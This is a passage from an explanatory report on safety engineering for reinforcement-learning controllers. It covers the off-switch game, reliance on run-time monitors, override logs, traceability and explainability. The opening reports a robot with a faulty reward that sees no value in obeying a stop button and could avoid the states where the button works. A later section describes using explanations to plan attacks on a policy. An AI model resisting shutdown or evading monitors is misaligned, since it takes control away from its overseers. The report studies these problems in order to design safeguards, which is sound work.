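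The main objection, from Carey's (2017) *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, is that the robot's uncertainty must itself be correct. In Carey's example, there is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign in the robot's model of the reward. In half of those cases the person loses 50 because of what the robot does, while the most anyone can gain is 2. The expected loss of 2.5 outweighs any gain, and a stop button does not help, because the faulty robot calculates no benefit from obeying it. If engineers hard-code obedience to the button, the person can gain an average of 0.9. The losses return if the robot can avoid the states in which the button works.

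Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on one small verified module rather than on a complete and correct model of what people want. Functional-safety engineers already work this way when they route the stop signal around the controller. This approach is better for plant equipment, especially since ordinary RL controllers treat their reward as given and so lack the uncertainty that the Off-Switch Game relies on. *The Veto Variable* (2026) draws the same boundary. Engineers can still take a useful habit from the game by treating an override as evidence that the reward may be wrong.

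### Training with a monitor

Automatic monitors intervene far more often than people do, particularly early in training, when the policy is still poor. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 controllers to find out whether they come to depend on the monitor. The tasks were keeping a pendulum upright and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. In the docking tasks, the monitor enforced speed limits that tightened as the craft approached.

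They compared five arrangements:

- no monitor;
- no monitor, but a penalty for breaking a safety limit;
- a monitor and no penalty;
- a monitor and a penalty whenever it intervened;
- a monitor whose corrected action went into the training data in place of the controller's own.

They ran each arrangement with 10 random seeds and tested the finished policies with the monitor on and off. The table gives the success rates for PPO with a monitor that simulates its backup manoeuvre before deciding whether to intervene.

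| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with monitor | Success without monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| 2D docking | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that controllers "sometimes" become dependent on the monitor, and that the random seed partly determines which ones do. Penalties made dependence less likely but did not eliminate it. Recording the corrected action worked badly with PPO. Pendulum controllers trained that way lasted all 200 steps with the monitor but only 65 on average without it.

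A controller can also have a high success rate and still behave unsafely. With a different monitor in 2D docking, controllers trained without a penalty still docked in 83% of tests after the researchers removed the monitor, but they broke a speed limit on about two-thirds of their steps. Those trained with a penalty broke it about once per run. Overall, training without a monitor and penalising violations was the most reliable approach, but it is practical only in simulation. Where training has to be safe throughout, Hamilton and colleagues recommend a monitor with a penalty. They also found that PPO benefits more from a monitor than soft actor-critic, the off-policy method they tested, but the evidence for this is weaker because the docking rewards had been tuned for PPO.

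Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, argue that a controller's dependence on its safety filter is not a problem if the filter stays in service. They also found that a small drone with a PPO policy trained without the filter followed its path poorly once the filter was active, while one trained with the filter flew more smoothly. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that, in theory, training with a suitable filter does not have to limit how well a policy can perform.

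A policy that depends on its monitor needs rescuing more often, which gives the monitor more chances to miss a dangerous situation. Suppose the monitor misses one in 1,000. A miss then occurs about every 83 years if the policy needs rescuing once a month, but about every six weeks if it needs rescuing every hour. Engineers should therefore test the policy in simulation with the monitor off, even if the plant will never run that way.

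### Retraining on operating logs

If engineers train a policy without interventions and then freeze it, later overrides do not change its weights, although an override may leave the plant in a state that training did not cover. Overrides do affect what the policy learns if engineers retrain it on operating logs, for example after a change in equipment or energy tariffs, because those logs contain the overrides.

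Suppose a log records that the water in a tank stood at 3.6 metres, the policy proposed full pump speed, the operator set 40% instead, and the level held steady. Engineers can treat that step in several ways. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the first four in the table. Hamilton and colleagues describe the fifth but did not test it.

| Treatment | What the training data contain | Likely effect |
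|---|---|---|
| Keep the proposed action | Full speed, level steady | Full speed looks safe, which is true only while someone overrides it |
| Keep it and add a penalty | Full speed, level steady, penalty | Discourages full speed, even if the operator was wrong |
| Substitute the executed action | 40%, level steady | Accurate about the plant, but no information about full speed |
| Use both | Full speed with a penalty, and 40% without | Discourages one action and shows the result of the other |
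| Add a simulated outcome | 40%, level steady; full speed, predicted overflow | Only as good as the model of the plant |
| Delete the step | Nothing | Full speed appears only on occasions when nobody had to intervene |

Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories is also likely to introduce a bias. In this example, deleting the step would remove the cases in which full speed was most dangerous.

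Which action to train on depends on the algorithm. On-policy methods should use the proposed action, since the policy has to learn from its own choices, while off-policy methods can use the executed one. PPO cannot properly learn from old logs because an earlier policy generated them. Engineers who use PPO can instead use the logs to improve their simulator and then retrain in it. This requires the executed action, because the water level responded to 40%, not to the proposed full speed.

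The operator's reason for intervening also matters. Penalizing the controller makes sense if the tank was about to overflow. But if a crew was working on the main, a penalty would teach the controller to avoid a good pump setting, as in the two-mains example. If the operator objected to something the reward leaves out, such as noise at night, engineers should correct the reward before they retrain. They can tell these cases apart only if the log contains the proposed command, the executed command and the reason for the override.

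## What has to be recorded so that a decision can be traced?

After an operator overrides a learned controller, engineers need two kinds of records to find out what went wrong and fix it. *Development traceability* connects a hazard to the requirement that addresses it, then to a reward term or constraint, a training scenario, a policy version and a test result. *Operational traceability* connects an action in service to the inputs, policy version, monitor state and human commands at that moment. Both include the policy version, so an investigator who starts from a strange pump command can work back to the tests that justified using that policy.

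### From a hazard to a test result

For a tank that overflows at 4 metres, a development trace might look like this:

| Link | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The tank overflows and floods the electrical room |
| Requirement | The water level stays below 3.8 m |
| Reward term | A penalty that grows as the level rises above 3.5 m |
| Constraint | A separate monitor slows the pump before the level reaches 3.8 m |
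| Training scenario | Demand halves within a minute while the level is 3.4 m |
| Policy version | Version 12, identified by a digital fingerprint of its weights |
| Test result | Highest level in 10,000 simulated nights: 3.71 m |

Engineers can look for requirements that have no training scenario or test, which means the work is unfinished. They can also look for reward terms that aren't linked to any requirement, since these may be teaching the policy something nobody asked for.

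These links are weaker than those in ordinary software. A programmer can change the code for pump efficiency without changing the overflow code, but training adjusts all of a policy's weights together. If engineers increase the reward for efficiency, the new policy may let the tank fill higher, even if the overflow penalty is unchanged. Every test result for the old policy then no longer applies, and only the evidence for the separate monitor carries over. EASA acknowledges that breaking down requirements may not fully describe learned behaviour.

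Training also creates requirements. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper (March 2024) covers supervised and unsupervised learning with frozen models, but much of its advice on records would suit RL too. EASA asks developers to identify requirements that arise during learning and have no parent requirement, and to pass them to the system's safety assessors. Reward weights probably belong in this group, because an assessor would want to know how much pressure loss the weights allow a pump controller to trade for a gain in efficiency.

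EASA also wants developers to keep the training, validation and test data, and the tools that processed them, under version control. The RL equivalents would include the simulator, reward code, scenarios and random seeds. The seeds matter because Hamilton and colleagues found that they partly determined whether a policy came to depend on its monitor.

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues propose SAFE-RL, a framework for organising this evidence. It connects safety goals to questions, and the questions to evidence that would answer them. For the tank, the goal might be to prevent overflow, one question might be whether training included sudden drops in demand, and the evidence would be the list of training scenarios. They demonstrated the framework on three RL applications for small drones,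 which suggests that developers can use it on real projects. Showing that it catches more faults than other methods would require a comparison.

### Declared conditions in place of code

Conventional aviation development follows a V shape. Engineers work down one side from system requirements to code, then up the other side through tests of larger and larger assemblies. EASA's version for machine learning is W-shaped because it adds a cycle for data and learning:

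1. Engineers write requirements for the learned component and declare the conditions it must handle.
2. They collect, prepare and check the training data. For RL, they would also build and check a simulator.
3. They train the model and verify it on data that it has not seen.
4. They convert the trained model into the version that will run on the aircraft's computer, and verify that version as well.
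5. They check again that the data covered the declared conditions, then test the finished component against its requirements.

The conversion can change behaviour, so it needs its own checks. For example, engineers may round a network's weights to fit it into a small computer, and the rounded network may choose a different action where two options were almost equally good. EASA requires developers to show that conversion has not harmed the properties they verified earlier. The operating log should identify the converted version because that is the version that acted.

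EASA declares conditions at two levels. The *operational domain* (OD) describes the conditions for the whole system, and the *operational design domain* (ODD) describes those for the learned component in more detail. Developers must trace each ODD entry to the matching OD entry where there is one. According to mefby, this pair serves as EASA's "proxy" for tracing an action to a written rule. The proxy is useful only if the list of conditions is good.

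### How engineers derive an ODD

In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center show how to write such a list. They used a simplified relative of ACAS X, the collision-avoidance system from the work on Safety Nets. Its neural networks compress a table of advice and were not trained by RL, but an RL developer would face the same task.

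They started with a description of how pilots would use the system. They then divided the airspace into six layers, looked for relevant conditions in each, and compiled an OD with 37 entries. Next they split the system into functions and found that only the choice of advice involved a neural network. Finally, they went through the OD and asked which entries mattered to each network. For the network that gives vertical advice, some of the results were:

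| Whole system (OD) | Vertical network (ODD) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude of 10,000 to 66,000 ft | Altitude difference of up to 10,000 ft either way | Only the difference between the aircraft matters |
| Any latitude and longitude | No entry | Location does not affect the advice |
| Visual or instrument flight rules | Same | The rules influence how aircraft behave |
| Positioning by GPS | GPS error of zero | Sensor errors would distort the inputs |
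| No entry | Pilot reaction time of zero | A slower pilot needs earlier advice |

The altitude difference comes from other entries. Each aircraft may climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute, so two aircraft converging vertically can close 10,000 feet within the network's 60-second horizon.

The entry for reaction time is the most questionable. Werner and colleagues set it to zero to match earlier research, but no pilot reacts instantly. At the maximum closing speed, a pilot who takes five seconds to respond loses more than 800 feet of separation. Taken literally, the ODD excludes every aircraft with a human pilot. This is a serious flaw in the example, but because the assumption is listed, a reviewer could object to it before anyone flew with the system.

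A missing entry is harder to spot, and software that checks conditions in flight will not detect a problem with something that isn't on its list. Werner and colleagues compare their horizontal ODD with one for the same use from MLEAP, a research project on approving machine learning for aviation. The MLEAP list has only six entries. It omits the type of aircraft, so helicopters could end up in the training data. It also omits how fast the aircraft must be able to turn, which can change the best advice.

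Werner and colleagues judged that their method fully met 8 of the 11 EASA requirements they considered and partly met the other three. One gap was in the ODD. EASA wants it to state how often different values occur as well as their ranges, but they left most of the frequencies blank until someone collects the data. RL makes the frequencies harder to specify because the policy influences which states the equipment visits. For example, a retrained pump controller might keep the tank fuller than its predecessor, which would change the distribution of water levels.

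Their table format also cannot express conditions that depend on each other or on time. For example, it can be used to specify that a tank's level may be 3.7 metres and that its pump may run at full speed, but not that the two must never occur together for more than a minute.

### A record of one overridden action

Suppose the tank has a learned controller, a monitor that slows the pump near 3.8 metres, and an operator. As in the earlier tank example, the level rises by 0.0025 metres a second at full pump speed. One night the operator overrides the controller, and the log contains this invented record:

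| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record number | 481,207, with a fingerprint of the previous record |
| Time | 02:14:07 |
| Policy version | Version 12, with a fingerprint of the converted weights |
| Inputs to the policy | Level 3.38 m, measured at 02:12:39; pump speed 100%; current demand |
| Other readings | Backup level sensor 3.60 m; high-level switch on since 02:13:27 |
| ODD check | All inputs within range |
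| Proposed action | Pump speed 100% |
| Monitor state | On, version 3; calculated margin 0.42 m; no intervention |
| Human command | Pump speed 40%, from operator console 2 |
| Operator's reason | High-level alarm |
| Command sent to the pump | 40% |
| Measured pump speed | 97%, falling |

The operator acted 40 seconds after the alarm, when the water was at 3.60 metres. At full pump speed, the tank would have overflowed 160 seconds later. The policy and the monitor were both using a reading of 3.38 metres that was 88 seconds old, so the monitor calculated a margin of 0.42 metres when the real margin was 0.20. If the reading had stayed frozen and nobody had intervened, the monitor would have kept calculating the same margin while the tank overflowed.

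The ODD check found nothing wrong because 3.38 metres is an ordinary water level and the ODD had no entry for the age of a reading. Engineers should add that entry, repair the sensor connection and give the monitor an independent sensor. They shouldn't retrain the policy with a penalty for this override, because full speed may have been a reasonable choice at 3.38 metres.

A simpler log would lose much of this. If the software had recorded the best available water level instead of the one the policy received, the record would contain 3.60 metres and a proposal for full speed, and the policy would look reckless. A record of only the command sent to the pump would not show that the controller and the operator had disagreed. The fingerprint of the previous record helps investigators detect whether someone has changed or deleted an entry.

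With a frozen policy, engineers can also replay the decision. They give version 12 the recorded inputs and confirm that it proposes full speed. Then they change the level to 3.60 metres. If the policy now slows the pump, the stale reading explains the event. If it still proposes full speed, they have a second fault to investigate. Some policies choose partly at random or carry information from one step to the next, so replaying their decisions also requires the random numbers or the policy's internal memory.

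A replay shows what the policy does with given inputs, but not why training produced a policy that behaves that way. Engineers need explanation methods to find out why, and even these may not give a reliable answer.

### Why one record is not enough

The record at 02:14:07 contains a stale reading but not the cause. Earlier records might show that the connection failed after a software update, or that it had dropped out briefly on each of the past five nights. Later records would show whether the level stopped rising at 40% speed.

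Recording sequences of actions is particularly important in RL because a mistake may lie in the whole series, as when a delivery vehicle spends too many steps in damaging zones.

EASA asks for enough data to establish the nature, time and severity of each departure from expected behaviour. The data must also let people reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs during the event and, as far as possible, before it. Recording has to start no later than when the system begins operating and continue until it stops.

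EASA expects these records to serve three groups. Operators use them to check that day-to-day use is safe. Developers use them to look for drift, such as inputs that no longer match the conditions they originally assumed. Accident investigators may also need voice communications or images of the operator's workstation to find out where cooperation between person and machine failed. On an aircraft, the investigators' copy must be in memory that can survive a crash. All three groups need tools that make the data readable.

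A heating controller that acts every three minutes needs very little storage for its records, but a controller that acts 1,000 times a second and stores 400 bytes each time produces about 35 gigabytes a day. Engineers may then prefer to keep full detail only around alarms and overrides, using a running buffer to save the minutes before each one.

The length of that buffer matters. In the Tempe collision, a recorder that started with the alert, 0.2 seconds before impact, would have missed all the changes in how the system classified the pedestrian. Recording only around alarms misses failures that trigger none, so engineers should also keep some ordinary periods in full detail.

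### What the law requires people to keep

Legal requirements are much less detailed than EASA's guidance. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Article 12 specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, so the supplier of a learned pump controller must decide which fields to include. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers.

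| Law | What people must keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Automatic logs | A period suited to the system's purpose, at least six months |
| AI Act, Article 18 | Technical documentation | Ten years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Versions of safety software, and data about interventions | Five years after each upload |
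| EU Machinery Regulation | Data on safety-related decisions by self-evolving systems | One year after collection |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Events in automated lane keeping | National law decides |

The AI Act requires much of the development trace to be kept for ten years but allows the operational trace to be deleted after six months. Six months is short for equipment whose behaviour changes with the seasons. An engineer investigating a heating controller in January might find no records from the previous winter. However, six months is only the minimum, and a provider could struggle to argue that it suits such a system.

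The Machinery Regulation's longer retention periods have a limited scope. "Intervention" seems to refer mainly to changes to the machine's software or configuration, so it may not cover an operator who briefly slows a pump. Manufacturers have to provide the data only when an authority makes a reasoned request, and only to demonstrate conformity.

The recorder in an automated car has the more limited purpose of establishing whether the driver or the system was in control. Under UN Regulation No. 157, it records when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or has a serious failure. It also records the reason for a switch-off, such as the driver braking. It does not have to store everything the system's sensors detected, so it could show that a driver overrode the system without showing what the system had failed to detect.

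In aviation, EASA's November 2025 proposal responds to the section of the AI Act that contains Article 12, but the six-month minimum retention periods are in the next section. Issue 02 of the concept paper calls for developers to manage retention periods but does not specify their length.

### When the policy keeps learning

A policy that learns in service has no single version number. If it updates after every action, each record must identify the weights that produced that action. Storing every set of weights is often feasible. A small policy with 100,000 weights takes about 0.4 megabytes, so saving it every three minutes would fill about 70 gigabytes a year. Engineers could instead save the starting weights and repeat the training from the log, but small rounding differences between computers can accumulate until the rebuilt policy no longer matches the original.

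Development traceability is the harder problem. If a full set of tests takes an hour and the policy updates every three minutes, the policy will have changed 20 times before the results arrive. Engineers could let a copy learn in shadow mode, where its actions do not reach the equipment, then periodically freeze it, test it and release it as a new version. This links each released version to its test results but delays updates to the equipment. Engineers who want immediate updates have to rely mostly on the monitor, whose evidence does not depend on the policy version.

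The operating log also becomes training data, so its errors can enter the policy. In the tank example, the log contains 88 seconds when the pump ran at full speed but the recorded level stayed at 3.38 metres. A policy trained on those records could learn that full speed does not raise the water level. Engineers would need to screen the data before each update and list which records influenced each version. They would also have to keep the records for as long as any policy trained on them remained in service, which could be many years.

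## Can a learned policy be explained well enough to act on?

Engineers can often explain a learned policy well enough to find faults in it before it goes into service. There is much less evidence that explanations help an operator decide during an event whether to override the controller.

### Who needs the explanation

EASA distinguishes two kinds of explainability by audience. *Operational explainability* is for people who use the system, such as pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers. It should let them anticipate what the system will do and judge whether a particular action is appropriate. *Development explainability* is for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators. It should let them connect the model's inputs to its outputs, find the conditions in which it performs badly, and check for unintended behaviour.

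*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study of a hypothetical trial in London's airspace, shows how much these needs can differ. An RL-trained adviser recommends turns and altitude changes, and a human controller decides whether to pass them on to pilots. The controller needs to know within seconds why a particular aircraft should turn now and by the recommended amount. A developer investigating an odd recommendation wants to know which parts of the reward shaped it and how uncertain the policy was. A regulator wants evidence that relates the adviser's behaviour to the standards that human controllers must meet.

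The timing of an explanation matters most for operators. If a system can lower the landing gear, EASA wants it to tell the crew beforehand, because lowering the gear changes how the aircraft flies. But in time-critical situations, EASA sees no benefit in explaining an action in real time. The crew then has to rely on what it learned about the system in training, which EASA calls "latent explainability".

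EASA lists building trust among the purposes of operational explainability, but notes that an explanation warning of a malfunction will not increase trust. Such a warning may be the most valuable explanation an operator gets, so trust is a poor measure of whether explanations work.

### A pump policy with a hidden flaw

Suppose a pump fills a tank that overflows at 4 metres. The pump can be off or run at 40% or 80% of full speed. A neural network chooses the setting from the water level and a forecast of demand, and after training it happens to behave like this:

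| Water level | Low demand forecast | High demand forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3 m | 40% | 80% |
| 3 m or above | Off | 80% |

This usually works, because high demand soon draws the water down. But if the forecast is wrong, the pump keeps running until the tank overflows. The engineers have only the network's weights, so they don't know this.

One evening the forecast is high, the pump is running at 80%, and the water is at 3.4 metres and rising by 10 centimetres a minute. The operator has six minutes before the tank overflows and wants to know why the pump is still on.

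### Attributing the action to its inputs

SHAP (short for "Shapley additive explanations") starts from the policy's average output and divides the difference between that average and the actual output among the inputs. The share of input $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f_{S \cup \{j\}} - f_S\bigr]$$

where $F$ is the set of all inputs and $f_S$ is the average output when the inputs in $S$ have their actual values and the others vary as they do in a set of background data. With two inputs, this means revealing them in both possible orders and averaging the results.

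If the four situations in the table are equally common, the average speed is 50%. Revealing only the level, 3.4 metres, gives an average of 40%, because the pump could be off or at 80%. Revealing only the forecast gives 80%, and so does revealing both. The shares are therefore

$$\phi_{\text{forecast}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(80-50)+(80-40)\bigr] = 35 \qquad \phi_{\text{level}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(40-50)+(80-80)\bigr] = -5$$

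and 50 + 35 − 5 = 80. The operator learns that the forecast is the main reason and can check whether it still looks right, which is useful.

The −5 is misleading, though, because the level makes no difference while the forecast is high. The arithmetic is correct, but the −5 comes entirely from situations with a low forecast. An operator could easily take it to mean that the controller is allowing for the level and will slow the pump further as the tank fills. The result also depends on the background data. If engineers used only mornings with a high forecast, the average would be 80% and both inputs would score zero.

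Bezold, Wagner and colleagues combined SHAP with two other methods to examine a policy for air compressors in a tool factory (*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, 2025). The full system had three 30 kW compressors, one fixed-speed and two variable-speed. In a simulation based on factory data, the policy used about 4% less energy than the existing controller on one representative day.

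They first gave the policy invented inputs, holding the pressure at values from 7.9 to 8.3 bar and raising the forecast demand from zero to three times the capacity of the largest compressor. At the lower pressures, the policy increased its output as demand grew, with jumps where it brought in another compressor. Next they took 800 random states and measured how much a tiny change in each input altered the output. Finally they calculated SHAP values for 120 states against a background of 1,024.

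Pressure was the most influential input in every configuration under both scoring methods. The methods agreed less well on the other inputs. With three compressors and a three-step forecast, one compressor's current level scored 28% as much as pressure under SHAP but 8% under the tiny-change method. Both figures may be right, because SHAP compares an action with the average action, while the tiny-change method measures only the effect of tiny changes from the current inputs. In the tank example, a tiny change in the level or the forecast would not change the action, so both inputs would score zero under the tiny-change method.

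Bezold and colleagues also explained single decisions. With pressure at its minimum and forecast demand at its maximum, the policy's total output was 6.85 above the baseline. Pressure contributed 5.34 and the forecast 3.46, while the three compressors' current levels subtracted 1.28, 0.62 and 0.05. These contributions make physical sense, but the total is odd because the researchers describe the outputs as fractions of each compressor's maximum, so three compressors should add up to 3 at most. The 6.85 is presumably the network's raw output before software limits it, in which case part of the explanation covers output that the compressors will never produce. Because the scores explain only the total, an engineer can't use them to learn why the policy chose one compressor over another.

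After only five rounds of training, one compressor's level ranked above pressure in the attributions. Bezold and colleagues conclude that attributions are informative only once a policy is reasonably good. But a strange ranking is still useful to an engineer, because it suggests that the policy is not good yet.

These tests support the claim that the policy responds sensibly to pressure and demand in the states they covered, but they show little about what keeps it safe. As printed, the reward penalises energy costs, excess pressure and excess switching but not too little pressure, so on its own it would favour turning every compressor off. Something else in the simulation must have prevented this, and attributing the policy's actions to its inputs would not identify it.

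### When the policy turns out to be simple

Attribution is more useful when it leads engineers to a rule they can check. De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for the Analysis of Reinforcement Learning*, applied SHAP to a simulated flight controller that learns while it flies. Its policy was a network with one hidden layer of 10 neurons, and its task was to follow commanded pitch or roll rates. Earlier work had found that in ordinary flight it learned linear rules, which move the control surface in proportion to the inputs. The 2023 study tested the controller at steep angles to the airflow and with large sideslip, where an aircraft's response is far from linear.

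The learned rules were still nearly linear, but their slope kept changing. De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen compare this to an extreme form of gain scheduling, in which a conventional autopilot switches between linear rules as flight conditions change. Certified aircraft already use gain scheduling, so control engineers have methods for checking it.

The explanation is written for RL researchers and control engineers, not pilots. It can also go out of date quickly, because the controller keeps learning and a slope may change from one minute to the next. A network with 10 hidden neurons is unusually small, so a larger policy may not be this simple.

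### Copying the policy into a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. Engineers can train one to imitate a neural network and then read the tree. The best-known method is VIPER, which Bastani and colleagues published in 2018. For the pump, it would work like this:

1. Run the trained policy in a simulator and record each state and the action the policy chose.
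2. Resample the records so that states in which a wrong action would be costly appear more often.
3. Fit a small tree that predicts the action from the state.
4. Let the tree run the simulated pump, and record the states it reaches.
5. Look up what the original policy would have done in those states, and add the answers to the records.
6. Repeat from step 2 several times and keep the tree that performs best.

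Steps 4 and 5 matter because a slightly wrong tree may let the water reach a level that the original policy never allowed. Without them, the tree would have no examples of how to recover. For step 2, VIPER weights each state by

$$w(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated return, as in Q-learning. At 2 metres, the best pump setting might be worth 50 and the worst 48, for a weight of 2. At 3.7 metres they might be worth 50 and 10, for a weight of 40. The second state would then appear 20 times as often, so the tree learns it more accurately.

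The finished tree might read: if the demand forecast is high, run at 80%; otherwise, switch off at 3 metres or above and run at 40% below that. A water engineer would probably notice at once that the first branch ignores the level, a flaw that the SHAP value of −5 obscured.

Engineers still have to decide whether to run the tree or the original network. If they run the tree, its explanation is exact, but it may perform worse than the network. If they run the network, the tree may misdescribe what it does in a rare but important state. For a controller that acts every three minutes, even a tree that matches the network in 99% of steps would choose a different action about five times a day.

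Trees can also become too large to read. Suppose the correct pump speed is the average of two inputs, each on a scale from 0 to 100. A tree that tests one input at a time needs about 10,000 end points to stay within half a point of that average, although an equation can state the rule in one line. A tree would therefore explain the nearly linear flight controller poorly, but it suits a pump with three settings.

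### Training a readable policy from the start

Designers can avoid imitation by restricting training to policies that people can read. For the pump, they might allow only rules of the form

$$\text{speed} = a + b \times \text{forecast} - c \times \text{level}$$

and let RL choose the numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$. Reviewers then read the same rule that runs the pump. Lazarus and colleagues took this approach when they limited their parachute monitor to a weighted sum.

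*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists 54 works that train readable policies directly and 34 that copy an opaque policy into a readable form, half of them using decision trees. The directly trained policies include rule sets, trees, equations and short programs. The largest group, with 20 works, is hierarchical policies, where a high-level policy chooses between subtasks such as "fill the tank" and "hold the level". Researchers originally developed these to improve performance. An operator could see which subtask is active, but a neural network may still carry it out.

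A readable form may not be able to express the best policy. The weighted sum can't reproduce the pump table, in which a high forecast adds 40 points of speed when the tank is low and 80 when it is high. This restriction helps here, because a weighted sum with a positive $c$ slows the pump as the tank fills. In a plant where the right response to one reading depends on another, the same restriction would waste energy or make control worse.

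### Showing what would have been different

Contrastive explanations, also called counterfactual explanations, describe what would have led the controller to act differently. For the pump, an explanation might be that the controller would switch it off if the demand forecast were low, but not in response to any rise in the water level. An operator who knows this won't wait for the rising water to stop the pump, and can step in before the tank overflows.

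Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, compared four ways of generating these explanations. Their policy moved bicycles between five stations in a simulation modelled on New York's bike-share system. They chose 100 states in which the best and worst actions led to very different results. All four methods found an explanation for 99% of the states, but three of them took 35, 71 and 191 seconds on average.

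In the earlier overflow example, the operator had only a minute. Of the first three methods, only the 35-second one would finish in that time, and the operator would still have to read the result. The fourth method took less than a millisecond, but it first needed more than half a day of preparation. Only 82% of its explanations described possible situations. The rest broke basic rules, such as the limit on how many bicycles a station can hold.

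The slower methods may suit investigators better. One searches for changes to past actions that would have led to a different decision, which is more useful after an incident than during one. Another examines what could change in the future, which is closer to what an operator wants to know.

An explanation can also show where an action is likely to lead. *xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) trains two estimators for a finished policy, one to predict future reward and the other to predict the cost of future safety violations. The software groups similar states in a diagram, labels each group with both estimates, and marks whether each action was taken for the task or for safety. For the pump, an engineer might see a group labelled "nearly full, high forecast" with a high overflow risk and an arrow marked "task".

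Shefin and colleagues report errors of less than 33.5% in the risk estimates, even when an adversary interfered with the policy. That may be accurate enough for an engineer searching for weak spots, but an operator deciding whether to stop a pump would want smaller errors, especially if the estimates tend to understate the risk. The researchers also used the explanations to plan attacks on one policy, and attacking half the time reduced its safety by about 72%. They then repaired the policy without retraining it, by adding a shield and a separate safe policy. This is good evidence that explanations help developers find faults, although an attacker with the same diagram could find them too.

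### Do people make better decisions?

Shefin and colleagues tested people's understanding under nine conditions that combined different explanations with different ways of making a policy safer. Participants who saw a diagram of the whole policy understood it better than those who saw only explanations of single actions. However, xSRL, whose diagram includes risk estimates, did about as well as an older diagram without them, so the estimates did not clearly improve comprehension. The researchers also report that, in a further test, xSRL helped participants pick the safer of two policies.

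An engineer or a buyer might have to choose between policies, whereas an operator has to decide about one action, under time pressure and with other alarms sounding. Gajcin and colleagues cite a controlled study in which contrastive explanations of RL policies supported people's decisions, but the methods they review have mostly been run on simple games.

In a 2021 study of a different kind of AI, Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI system's help. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve the combined performance of person and machine. The participants were not running equipment, but a control-room operator could also accept a wrong action because it came with an explanation, since a display reading "forecast +35, level −5"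 gives the impression that someone has thought about the level.

The air traffic case study also warns that reading explanations competes for attention with watching the traffic, the task they are supposed to support. A fair trial would therefore include some wrong recommendations and compare operators' decisions with and without explanations. It would measure how often operators catch the wrong recommendations, how often they reject good ones, and how long each decision takes, none of which a questionnaire about trust would measure.

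### Readable policies or strong monitors?

The air traffic case study raises the question of whether regulators should consider an adviser safe if it performs well but its developers can't fully explain its recommendations. Those who would say no want only readable policies. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known argument for this position in 2019, though she was writing about AI predictions in high-stakes decisions, not control. She argued that a separate explanation can never be completely faithful to a model, because a completely faithful explanation could replace the model. She also disputed the assumption that readable models must be less accurate, at least when their inputs are meaningful quantities. The European pilots' association objects to black boxes for related reasons.

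Engineers who favour run-time monitors hold instead that safety should not depend on understanding the policy. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) add that people can leave the policy opaque and explain the shield, the part that blocks unsafe actions. They argue that this keeps RL's performance and its ability to handle large problems.

A shield also needs explaining, because it is typically a huge table of permitted actions. One tree for the whole table would be too large to read, partly because a shield may allow several actions in the same state. Rieder and colleagues split the explanation into three smaller trees. In their example, a vehicle at position 3 is approaching an object at position 7, and an operator asks why it may not keep its speed. The first tree classifies the situation as critical because the object is between 3 and 10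 metres away. The second shows that only braking is safe at less than 5 metres. The third shows that at its present speed the vehicle would reach position 5, where even braking would lead to a collision within two steps.

These trees are several orders of magnitude smaller than the original shield, and the last one gives an operator a reason to accept the intervention. But they explain only why the shield blocked an action, not why the policy chose a particular action from those that remained. They also depend on the model engineers used to calculate the shield, so if the real brakes are weaker than the modelled ones, the explanation will be wrong even though it is clear.

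A monitor that stops the tank's pump at 3.8 metres would prevent a flood even if nobody discovered the flaw in the policy. It would not stop the policy from wearing out the pump or leaving one district short of water unless someone had set limits for those too. A reviewer who can read the policy might notice harms that nobody listed. But a readable policy can still act on a frozen sensor reading, so a plant that could hurt people needs an independent monitor either way.

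The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much performance people should give up for a policy they can read. Developers can measure the loss by training a readable policy and an opaque one in the same simulator. If a readable policy achieved most of the compressor controller's 4% energy saving, the factory would have little reason to run an opaque one. The case for an opaque policy is stronger in a fusion machine, where readable rules may not control the plasma well enough and nobody could read an explanation in the 20 milliseconds before damage starts. There, engineers should base the safety case on the monitor and use explanations of the policy only to look for faults.

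## How can anyone show that the reward matches what people want?

Nobody can show that a reward matches what people want in every situation. Engineers can compare its scores with people's judgements in specific cases, and they can set some safety limits outside the reward. Even simple checks have revealed serious errors in published rewards.

### The price of a collision

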